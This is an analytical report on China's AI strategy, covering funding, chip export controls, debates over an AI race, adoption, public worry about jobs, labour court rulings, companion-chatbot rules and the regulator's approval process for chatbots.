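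The sums are still large. In March 2025 the NDRC, the economic planner, announced a $138 billion venture fund for technology. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is worth $47.5 billion. Williams treats both as signs of China's determination to lead in AI, but neither is reserved for AI. The venture fund covers technology in general and includes private money, and the Big Fund supports an industry that also makes chips for cars and washing machines. The totals are also a poor guide to results. In the 2010s, during the Big Fund's corrupt first round, billions of dollars went into failed projects, including a plant in Wuhan that never produced a chip.

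Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams. The city of Hefei alone runs twelve government-backed venture funds and has become a centre for electric vehicles and quantum computing. Other cities want to repeat its success. Even Moutai, a grain liquor maker controlled by Guizhou province, has created two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. But local governments' income from property and taxes is falling, so they may not be able to sustain this spending.

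This was the background to Xi's warning in January 2026 against rushing into new industries together. Several cities can each build a data centre that nobody needs, and each mayor can still report a success. Beijing cannot easily suppress the local enthusiasm that leaves some data centres idle, because it also produced Hefei's success. Outside observers who add up local announcements will therefore overestimate China's effort.

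Chinese AI companies don't have much money by American standards. Private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025 and $258.9 billion in the United States, according to the Stanford University report summarised in Wilkins's *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*. These figures leave out China's state funds, so the true gap is smaller. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares companies' spending plans. Alibaba intends to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

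If Beijing thought its survival depended on having the best model, it would need to close this gap with public money. The two state funds total less than a third of what the four American companies planned to spend in one year, and the funds have to last much longer and pay for many other things.

### Chips, electricity and export controls

A shortage of advanced chips may constrain Chinese AI companies more than a shortage of money. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. With less computing power, Chinese companies are less able to train very large models and to serve many customers at once.

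The export controls made China's pursuit of self-reliance much easier to defend, though they did not start it. Xi already wanted core technologies in Chinese hands in 2018, and Williams cites the American policy expert Gregory Allen for the point that China's campaign to build its own chip industry is older than the controls. But before October 2022, an official who wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on inferior Chinese chips had to explain why companies should not buy better ones from the American firm Nvidia. Afterwards, the official could point to the controls. Chinese AI companies, which had been happy to buy from Nvidia, now had a commercial reason to want a Chinese supplier as well.

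Huawei and two smaller designers, Biren and Moore Threads, stepped up work on AI chips after the controls. Chinese chipmakers also spent over $26 billion in 2024 on older lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, because they could not buy the newest ones. Williams nonetheless thinks the controls are working as intended, since they force China to spend heavily and still slow it down. He doubts that Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC can soon make enough chips to meet demand.

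Liu is much more confident that pressure makes China stronger, and cites three historical cases. China built nuclear weapons and missiles after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, a satellite navigation system after the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and a space station after American law shut it out of the international one. These cases are good evidence that a foreign cut-off can strengthen Beijing's resolve, but weaker evidence that China will succeed with chips. In each case the government was the main customer and could accept almost any price, whereas AI companies need hundreds of thousands of good chips at prices that let them compete. Liu also picks only projects that worked, which excludes failures such as the Wuhan plant.

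American policy has been erratic, which helps Chinese advocates of self-reliance. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under conditions, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years can't depend on either decision lasting.

Because self-reliance serves so many purposes, China's spending on it is weak evidence of what the country wants from AI. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would need its own chips, but so would one that only wanted to stop foreigners from switching off its hospitals' software. The security minister Chen Yixin's talk of a struggle against blockade is consistent with either aim.

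Electricity is China's great advantage. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States added 54, according to SAN's *US is winning the AI race but China might've found a shortcut*. VandeHei cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much as the United States over the next five years. The extra power lets China build data centres quickly and run less efficient chips. But China also needs it for factories, cars and air conditioners, and would have built most of the capacity without AI.

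The US has misjudged a rival before by inferring its plans from its capacity. According to the *Foreign Policy* article, in the late 1950s the US Air Force forecast 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960, based on what Soviet factories could produce. The forecast was wrong and helped to justify an American build-up.

### What China is racing for

In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the usual American account that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and largely agree with him.

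In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the assumptions behind the idea of a decisive lead, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, a leader could keep its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he disagrees with people who assume that Beijing has already accepted this theory and is acting on it.

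Some of those people had something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote and traces the story to 2017, when American technology and defence circles read China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. A company that wants contracts or lighter regulation can also be right about China, so its motives justify checking its claims but not rejecting them.

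China's behaviour is better evidence. Rendall and colleagues do not see in it the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so American rivals can download and study them. A government that believed those models would soon determine who rules the world would be foolish to allow this. But this shows only what Beijing thinks of today's models, and Beijing could still forbid companies to publish a more powerful one.

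Williams makes a serious case on the other side. He opens with Xi's phrase "front line and main battlefield of international competition", which he presents as Xi's view of the struggle for leadership in AI and innovation. Xi was describing science and technology in general, in a June 2024 speech to scientists, and Chen used almost the same words about high technology in April 2026. The phrase is good evidence that Chinese leaders see technology as a contest between countries, but it does not single out AI, let alone superintelligence.

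Williams also describes the army's plans for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would help to command forces, direct swarms of drones and confuse an enemy. He thinks the armed forces will be among the main beneficiaries of China's AI drive. But he cites a 2023 RAND study that found Chinese military writers both enthusiastic and worried about lagging behind the Americans. The military program is the part of China's AI effort that looks most like an arms race, though an army can want better drones and faster targeting without expecting to build AI smarter than any human.

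His article as a whole describes a decades-long rivalry over a technology that will become as ordinary as electricity. A more hawkish article in the Daily Caller (2025), republished by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, accuses Beijing of using subsidies and a protected home market to beat American companies on price and scale. Its examples of China "winning" are ByteDance in social media and Shein and Temu in online shopping. Both articles support the framing of AI as a race, but neither gives much reason to think Beijing is hurrying towards superintelligence.

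People who fear such a hurry can point to Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established firms now pursuing superintelligence, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that the subject was coming up more in China. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but finds that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are more interested in efficient models, adoption and integration. The state could quickly adopt a company's ambition as its own, but its published targets show no sign that it has.

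The disagreement is partly about the word "race". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a sprint to a finish line from an arms race, in which countries hide their work and deny technology to each other. It also describes an innovation race, which can have many winners, and a platform race, in which a country or company tries to get as many people as possible to build on its products. According to the paper, Washington is preparing for the sprint and the arms race, while Beijing increasingly competes on innovation and platforms.

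Both camps cite Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, which shows how easily they can argue about different things. Rendall and colleagues use his essay "A Costly Illusion of Control" to support the view that China isn't visibly trying to beat America to superintelligence. Williams cites him for the view that Xi and the Party elite are committed to "AI supremacy". Both views can be true if supremacy means that the world's factories, phones and software use Chinese AI.

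### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, gives a Chinese account of the difference in his chapter of the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He writes that the United States follows a "model-centric path". It treats AGI as the ultimate goal, relies on a handful of large companies to reach it, and supports them with data centres, research programmes and export controls. His examples include Stargate, a programme to build enormous data centres, and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brings frontier models into government science.

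According to Lu, China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The state builds computing networks, organises data, opens factories and public services to AI developers, and gets ministries to work together. Lu expects general abilities to accumulate as AI spreads through the economy. He says AGI is not the end point of this path, and that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept.

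The American path could bring breakthroughs sooner, but it concentrates computing power and data in a few firms and leaves little room to change course if large models stop improving. The Chinese path pursues several approaches at once, but this takes a great deal of coordination, and there is no way to predict when a breakthrough will come. Lu calls both strategies rational and ranks neither above the other.

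His account fits the published targets well, but it oversimplifies. He was writing in English for a publication that grew out of a dialogue with American experts, which gave him a reason to present a reassuring picture of China. His point about strategic documents doesn't cover what companies say. He also calls AGI a "strategic asset" and describes China's approach as a "pathway toward AGI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China doesn't want it. He describes a government that would welcome AGI but has not committed everything to getting it first.

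### Choice or necessity

It matters whether China chose this path or had no alternative. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the path to both constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's policy focus. An essay in American Affairs puts more weight on choice. It suggests that China's leaders sincerely, and possibly correctly, judge that most of the long-term benefits will come from spreading AI, not from owning the best model.

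The timing supports the essay, since Xi was already emphasising everyday uses of AI in 2018, well before the chip controls. But Liang's complaint about chips shows that at least one leading company would have done more at the frontier if it could. Policy and the chip shortage may both have favoured everyday uses so far. The shortage would ease if Huawei began to make good chips in large numbers, or if Washington dropped its controls. Beijing would then have to decide whether to concentrate the extra computing power in a few frontier laboratories or share it among ordinary users, and outsiders would learn more from that decision than from another speech.

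Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the winner will take everything.

China could also have a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues judge only how China talks and behaves in public, and published budgets leave out classified spending. China has built weapons in secret before, and it would have an obvious reason to hide an attempt to reach superintelligence first. The size of such a programme would make it hard to hide, though, because it would need many of China's best-known researchers and a very large share of its best chips, which are scarce enough that Chinese companies would notice losing them. A small classified project, or military access to a company's models, would be much easier to conceal. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against an enormous crash programme but poor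 evidence against anything smaller.

### Is adoption working?

Many observers think China is well ahead in adopting AI. Kevin Rudd, a China specialist and former Australian prime minister, told a conference in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI at scale, and points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

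An article in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval retold in Russian, disagrees and argues that the United States leads in adoption too. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, news reports described Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments rushing to install it. A few months later, analysts found that most of this adoption was shallow. Many institutions had bought a stand-alone machine with the model installed but had not connected it to their everyday software. Small hospitals often had no system that could collect the necessary data, and some rural ones still kept patients' records on paper. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records.

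OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that appeared in January 2026, followed a similar course. It is probably the "Crayfish" app that Yu Xiaohui described in *Qiushi*. Many enthusiasts installed it, but security flaws and disappointing performance soon limited its spread. According to the article, this happened because small businesses want reliable products that somebody else maintains, and China has far fewer of those.

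The article also blames AI Plus itself, arguing that local officials who follow the programme too literally may move resources from medicine, where AI has proved useful, to vaguer priorities such as "global cooperation". It gives no example, so this is speculative. Its second criticism is more convincing. When Beijing favours state-owned firms and picks national champions, it keeps products on the market that customers would otherwise have abandoned, and other companies have little reason to buy them.

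Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued for some time that China lags in putting AI to use. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cites the country's limited use of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. He told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading important technologies, and he argues more broadly that the spread of such technologies decides which great powers rise and fall. If he is right on both counts, Beijing has correctly identified the importance of spreading AI but is behind America in doing it.

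Surveys of AI use, including two that CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports, do not settle the matter:

| Measure | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in a McKinsey survey, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | CSIS |
| Working-age people using AI, Microsoft estimate, November 2025 | 15.4%, about 150 million | 26.3%, about 58 million | CSIS |
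| Companies' use of cloud computing | less than half the US rate | more than twice China's rate | Minval |
| Market for business software | about a tenth of the US market | about ten times China's | Minval |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2023–24 | 38 | 150 | Minval |
| Deployment of industrial robots with AI | nearly nine times the US rate | far fewer | Wilkins |

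The last four rows don't measure how many people use AI. Cloud computing and business software make it easier for an office to adopt AI, so the American lead in both is a good reason to expect faster adoption in America. But a Chinese company might skip a stage, as Chinese shoppers did when they took up mobile payments. Some of the article's other evidence is old, such as a 2022 cloud index and counts of joint papers by universities and companies from 2015 to 2019.

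The two surveys' results differ because they covered different groups and used different questions. Microsoft also probably has less complete data on Chinese users than on American ones, since most Chinese users choose Chinese products. Even so, none of these figures supports the claim that China is years ahead across the whole economy. China has a large lead in factory robots, but the United States is probably ahead in offices, hospitals and small firms, where software matters more than machinery.

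Chinese officials know about some of these weaknesses. The state news agency has listed poor exchange of technology between universities and industry among the five main shortcomings of the country's AI sector. Because China's leaders fear missing a technological revolution above all, they will most likely respond by pressing hospitals, schools and local governments to install AI faster, including in places that do not yet have the records or staff to use it safely.

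## Public worry, and how the government answers it

Officials who push AI into Chinese hospitals, schools and factories meet little open resistance. In international polls, people in China are among the most enthusiastic about AI and Americans among the most doubtful. But many Chinese workers expect to lose their jobs to AI, and since 2024 the Party has begun to worry about that fear. Its responses help show whether Beijing will slow AI down in response to public concern.

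### What the polls find

In November 2024 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG began one of the largest surveys of public attitudes to AI. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In China 69 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. New Savanna's blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes both figures from a New York Times article.

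In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. *China's Last Bus*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reports that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought so, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. The Chinese figure had risen nine percentage points since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI. Ipsos gave its 2025 Chinese results to Stanford and may not have published them itself, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

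Elite students gave similar answers. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which notes that public data on Chinese opinion about AI are rare, drew 1,028 responses from Tsinghua and Peking universities. According to the copy of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and about 7 per cent expected the reverse.

Some of the gap between the two countries comes from Americans' pessimism about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, about half or more in every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford's report. Americans' answers to questions about AI's risks may therefore partly reflect distrust of their government.

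Chinese respondents seem much less optimistic about AI when asked about losing work. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed about 11,800 professionals in 2025, and 85.5 per cent said AI might leave them unemployed within three years, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026).

| Question and survey | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (KPMG and Melbourne, 2024–25) | 69% | 35% | New Savanna |
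| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2025) | more than 85% | less than 45% | Asterisk |
| I might be out of work within three years because of AI (Cheung Kong, 2025) | 85.5% of professionals | no matching question | The Star |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew, 2024) | no matching question | 64% | Stanford HAI |

Chinese respondents to the Melbourne survey were also more worried than the headline figure suggests. Only 10 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but 67 per cent were concerned about bad outcomes and 51 per cent had experienced or seen one, according to the survey's China summary, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees, 78 per cent had relied on AI output at work without checking its accuracy, and 73 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. More than 40 per cent reported more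 work, stress and pressure.

### Reasons to discount the optimism

The Melbourne researchers surveyed people online, which in emerging economies tends to bring in too many young, urban and educated people. When they controlled for age and education, the differences between countries remained, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between China and the United States. But the controls can't account for the opinions of villagers who never saw the questionnaire, so the figures describe connected, mostly urban China better than the country as a whole.

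Self-censorship is harder to measure. A Chinese respondent has little reason to lie about whether a chatbot saves time, but may hesitate to tell a stranger that the state's safeguards are inadequate. The KPMG summary's finding that 69 per cent called current safeguards sufficient therefore calls for caution. In the same survey, 58 per cent of Chinese respondents worried about AI manipulating elections, although Chinese voters do not choose their national leaders. Some were presumably thinking of other countries, or answering a question that meant little to them.

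People's answers also reflect what they have heard. Vivian Wang, who wrote the New York Times article, suggested that the way the Chinese government and industry leaders talk about AI is part of the explanation. In March 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained to its readers why AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls", the usual Chinese metaphor for a livelihood. It presumably did so because some people were worried about losing their jobs to AI.

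The Cheung Kong result has weaknesses too. A statement that something "might" happen is easy to agree with, and the respondents were professionals, whose office work AI can already do in part. Ipsos also asked about jobs, and Chinese respondents were more hopeful than those in most other countries, both for themselves and for the job market. So the surveys' results don't differ simply because one asked about benefits and the other about jobs.

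Sheehan notes that China's state firms laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, while income per person grew twenty-five-fold between 1980 and 2020. People who lived through both could reasonably expect to lose a job and still end up better off. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan thinks that senior officials long assumed the same about AI and so worried little about unemployment.

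People who use AI out of fear can also look enthusiastic in a survey that asks only whether they use it. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues. Two weeks earlier, his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Fei said of AI that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it".

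### The taxi drivers of Wuhan

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service, Radish Run, in the city of Wuhan, where ordinary taxi drivers had already lost income to ride-hailing apps. In late June a local taxi company published a letter that was mostly about those apps but also accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Readers focused on the lines about driverless taxis. About two weeks later a Baidu car hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and who had no serious injuries. Opinion online was divided about the accident, but the argument about drivers' livelihoods became one of the top subjects on Chinese social media.

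Sheehan also heard a version in which drivers organised a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, until the service stopped working. He has not been able to find this version in print. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed every trace of it, though Sheehan thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual.

Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him that the affair had made officials take job losses seriously. He also informally asked about a dozen such people to rank seven risks of AI. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. The sample is tiny and he calls the exercise "very unscientific", but the change is large and matches what officials were writing by then.

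The drivers gained much less from it. Sheehan describes a change in officials' thinking but mentions no order to take robotaxis off the road.

Delivery riders had done better a few years earlier. In a September 2020 investigation, the magazine Renwu reported that delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. Readers were outraged and state media criticised the companies. In the summer of 2021 the government told the platforms to loosen their time limits and ensure riders earned at least the minimum wage. In *China on AI Job Loss*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Stephen G. treats the episode as a preview of how Beijing may handle AI and jobs.

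It is an imperfect preview. The riders wanted less demanding software, which the platforms could provide and still stay in business. The taxi drivers objected to competing with driverless taxis at all, and the government could have satisfied them only by restricting a technology it wants to spread.

### Dismissals blamed on AI

Office workers have had more success, at least on paper. In December 2025 Beijing's municipal labour bureau publicised an arbitration case against a technology company that had abolished an employee's post because of AI. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the circumstances under which it was signed, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator ruled that a material change must be unforeseeable and outside anyone's control, like a natural disaster, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to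 pay 791,815 yuan, or about $114,000. The bureau added that employers should first try retraining people, moving them to other posts or changing their contracts.

A court in Hangzhou, where many AI companies are based, also ruled for a dismissed worker in April 2026. The worker, surnamed Zhou, checked the quality of AI-generated text. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026), his employer told him that AI had affected his role, offered him a new post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Zhou won at arbitration, the company went to court and lost, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected its appeal. He received more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*.

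The court chose to publish the case just before International Workers' Day, as one of its "typical examples", according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The set's full title refers to protecting the rights of AI enterprises as well as workers. Chinese courts and labour bureaus publish typical cases to show others how to decide similar disputes. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the earlier arbitration would serve as a reference there and could influence decisions elsewhere, especially in the north.

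The ruling protects workers less than the headlines suggest. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the court found the company was not downsizing or in operational difficulties. An employer that is in trouble can therefore still cut jobs, and that could include a firm whose competitors have automated faster. One of the judges, Shi Guoqiang, said he did not believe AI could yet "substantially replace human workers". If that belief influenced the ruling, workers' protection will weaken as the models improve.

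Employers can also get around the rule by hiring on short contracts, using agency staff or waiting for people to leave. Users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that a company that dismisses people unlawfully risks little more than paying the severance it owed anyway. Many workers avoid arbitration because a record of it might put off their next employer. Sheehan had the same doubts, but a friend told him that workers bring such cases often and win them.

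Neither decision has stopped companies from cutting staff. By August 2026, according to Chan and Fu, the big Chinese technology companies had cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. The research firm IDC found that the share of industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. The industry ministry claimed only 30 per cent for large firms in late 2026, so it and IDC must have measured different things, but adoption appears to have continued by either measure.

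Sheehan guesses that the authorities want some friction to slow the change and gain time. An employer can still dismiss a worker at a cost of 260,000 yuan, but a manager will think harder before doing so.

### Jobs policy and the young unemployed

Youth unemployment makes public worry about AI more sensitive. VandeHei put the Chinese rate at 19 per cent in September 2026, about double the American one. AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The rate reached 21.3 per cent in mid-2023, before most Chinese companies had adopted the new models. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing it and resumed several months later with a different method. By the new method, the rate was already 18.9 per cent in August 2025, so it hardly changed over the next year, while AI spread quickly. But graduates who can't find work, and Party officials worried about their anger, may not care how much of the problem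 AI caused.

AI Plus tells officials to assess the risk to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In October 2025 Hunan province repeated both instructions in its own version, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. Sheehan had assumed that nobody would act on the call for assessments, but a standards committee soon wrote guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese regulators often start this way and become stricter later. They first asked for labels on AI-generated content in 2021 and settled the details only in 2025.

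Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported that on 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised an official document on AI's effect on jobs. Two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete. At the annual session of parliament in March the minister, Wang Xiaoping, talked about using AI to create jobs. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Gulf Times (*China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*) that the government seemed to care more about spreading and improving AI than about acting early on job losses. She thought this left the government room to respond later.

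The measures that followed fit her reading. The State Council's "employment-first" plan for 2026 to 2030 counts AI as a source of new jobs and businesses, according to Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. The plan offers a skills scheme for a million young people and about a million internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*. On 9 July the labour ministry issued two documents on AI and the workforce. People expected the ministry to protect them from AI, but it was also promoting it. One of the documents lists ways the state would like to see AI used in personnel work and social security, according to Trivium China's *Labor regulator addresses AI's role in HR and social security* (2026).

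People inside the system have proposed much more. Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the official trade union federation, pointed to foreign practices such as barring companies from replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in one type of job and charging an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 per cent to pay for unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFLYTEK, suggested special unemployment insurance and a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs.

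Such ideas cost money, and Xi dislikes large welfare programmes. In 2021 he warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Local governments, which would have to pay much of the bill, are short of cash. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million coal workers who lost their jobs, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Stephen G. doubts that local governments could do so again. Training and internships are cheaper, but they help only if they lead to jobs.

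VandeHei's claim that Beijing does not get agitated about white-collar job loss was fair in early 2024 but is too strong now, given the rulings, the assessments and the ministry's promises. He is right that the worry has not changed the main policy. China's ageing population is also a real argument for automation, since by 2050 the country is likely to have fewer than two working-age adults for each pensioner.

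### The OpenClaw craze

Many people who rushed to install the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 were worried about their careers. The commentator Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, wrote that what "looks like grassroots tech adoption is closer to grassroots career panic". Chinese media and video platforms had been promising a well-paid job to anyone who learned the newest AI tool. In a column that Mint republished, a Bloomberg writer noted that even people without technical training were willing to try the agent. That should worry safety researchers, because an agent acts on its user's computer and an inexperienced user is less likely to notice when it does something wrong.

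According to Sheehan, the official response came through the press. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, declared that both AI and anxiety about it must be controllable. It asked technology companies not to exaggerate what their products could do or to ignore security risks. It also told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

This advice was awkward for a state newspaper to give, because the government had spent the previous half-year telling every industry to adopt AI. The newspaper was more concerned about the panic than the software. The craze soon faded because of the software's faults, and probably would have faded without the editorial.

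### Companion chatbots

S&P Global (2026) found that about a quarter of AI users in China use the technology for companionship, about the same share as in India and South Korea. This means a great many people do so, and some of them will be lonely, ill or very young. The figure does not measure dependence, though, since it would also include someone who chats with an app on a dull train journey.

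The state went further here than it had for taxi drivers or programmers. In December 2025 the internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft required companies to warn people against excessive use and step in when a user showed signs of addiction. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the SCMP reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like agents that users could customise.

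Two of China's largest AI developers withdrew a working product because of a rule about its psychological effects. As far as Sheehan's account shows, no court or ministry had asked Baidu to do anything similar after the trouble in Wuhan.

### When the state gives way

A common view is that the Party yields to public worry only when it threatens order. The delivery riders' case fits this view well, since the riders were numerous, the public supported them, and new rules came within a year. The Wuhan drivers' case fits it partly, since their protest changed officials' minds but apparently didn't take any robotaxis off the road.

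The government has given less attention to workers who cannot easily act together. A part-time translator in Chengdu told Chan and Fu that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half over several years. Chinese media reported that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones was about 75 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as producers turned to AI. Actors and camera crews must have lost a lot of work, but most are scattered freelancers, and Chan and Fu mention no official help for them.

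Companion chatbots were easy to restrict, which explains the restrictions better than fear of unrest does. People who grow too attached to an app stay at home and are very unlikely to riot. Companion apps contribute little to factories or hospitals, so the CAC could restrict them without hurting AI Plus, and policing online content was already its job. Restricting robotaxis or workplace software would have hurt the uses of AI that the leadership wants most.

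The dismissal cases fall in between. Zhou and the Beijing employee were individuals with contracts who threatened no one. Officials publicised their cases because millions of other people were anxious and the companies would pay the compensation. So the Party seems to give way most readily when anger is widespread or when it gives up little by doing so, and it prefers concessions that leave the technology in use.

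International competition could make even the easy concessions harder to keep. Sheehan asks whether companies can keep workers whose jobs AI already does if their rivals abroad do not have to. He thinks China's dominance of many supply chains may give its manufacturers more room than they had 25 years ago. Leaders who believed the country was losing a contest for survival would presumably press the courts to stop getting in companies' way. China's leaders have so far done the opposite, which is slight evidence against the idea that Beijing puts speed above everything.

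In the KPMG survey, 63 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI needed regulation, but the complaints that reached officials were about wages, jobs and anxiety. None of these disputes was about frontier models escaping human control. This kind of public pressure may make a company slower to dismiss a translator, but it gives the company no reason to test its next model more carefully.

Foreigners also see only the complaints that the government doesn't suppress. If the Wuhan strike happened, censors erased the reports of it. When youth unemployment became embarrassing, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate. Courts choose which cases to call typical, and they are unlikely to include a worker who lost to an employer with better lawyers. Without a free press or competitive elections, nobody outside the government can count the protests that officials ignored or broke up, so the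 known cases probably make the government look more responsive than it is.

The Party can see public worry better than pollsters can, because its censors have to read angry posts before deleting them. Sheehan finds that officials follow online anger closely for that reason. These officials may well have known how much people feared for their jobs before pollsters asked about it.

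## Rules and enforcement: where safety has bound and where it has yielded

A Chinese company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. No American federal law requires anything similar, which is evidence against the view that the contest has made Beijing relax its controls on AI. But Chinese regulators use the approval process mostly to check what a model will say, above all about politics. Their warnings about AI that deceives people or escapes control are in documents that companies can legally ignore.

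### How a model reaches the public

The process is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They require any company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the CAC. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot.

The company first tests its own model against a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials rely on it when they decide whether to register a service. Under the version published in early 2024, the company needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.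 The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse every question about China.

The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, whose staff test the model themselves before the national office decides. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them in that year. Another 105 apps built on registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure. The process lets many products through, but the CAC names only the services it approves, so outsiders can't work out how many fail.

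After the launch, the company has to protect users' personal information, remove illegal output and retrain the model that produced it. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have also needed labels, some visible to the user and others hidden in the file. The labels are meant to make it harder to commit fraud or spread rumours.

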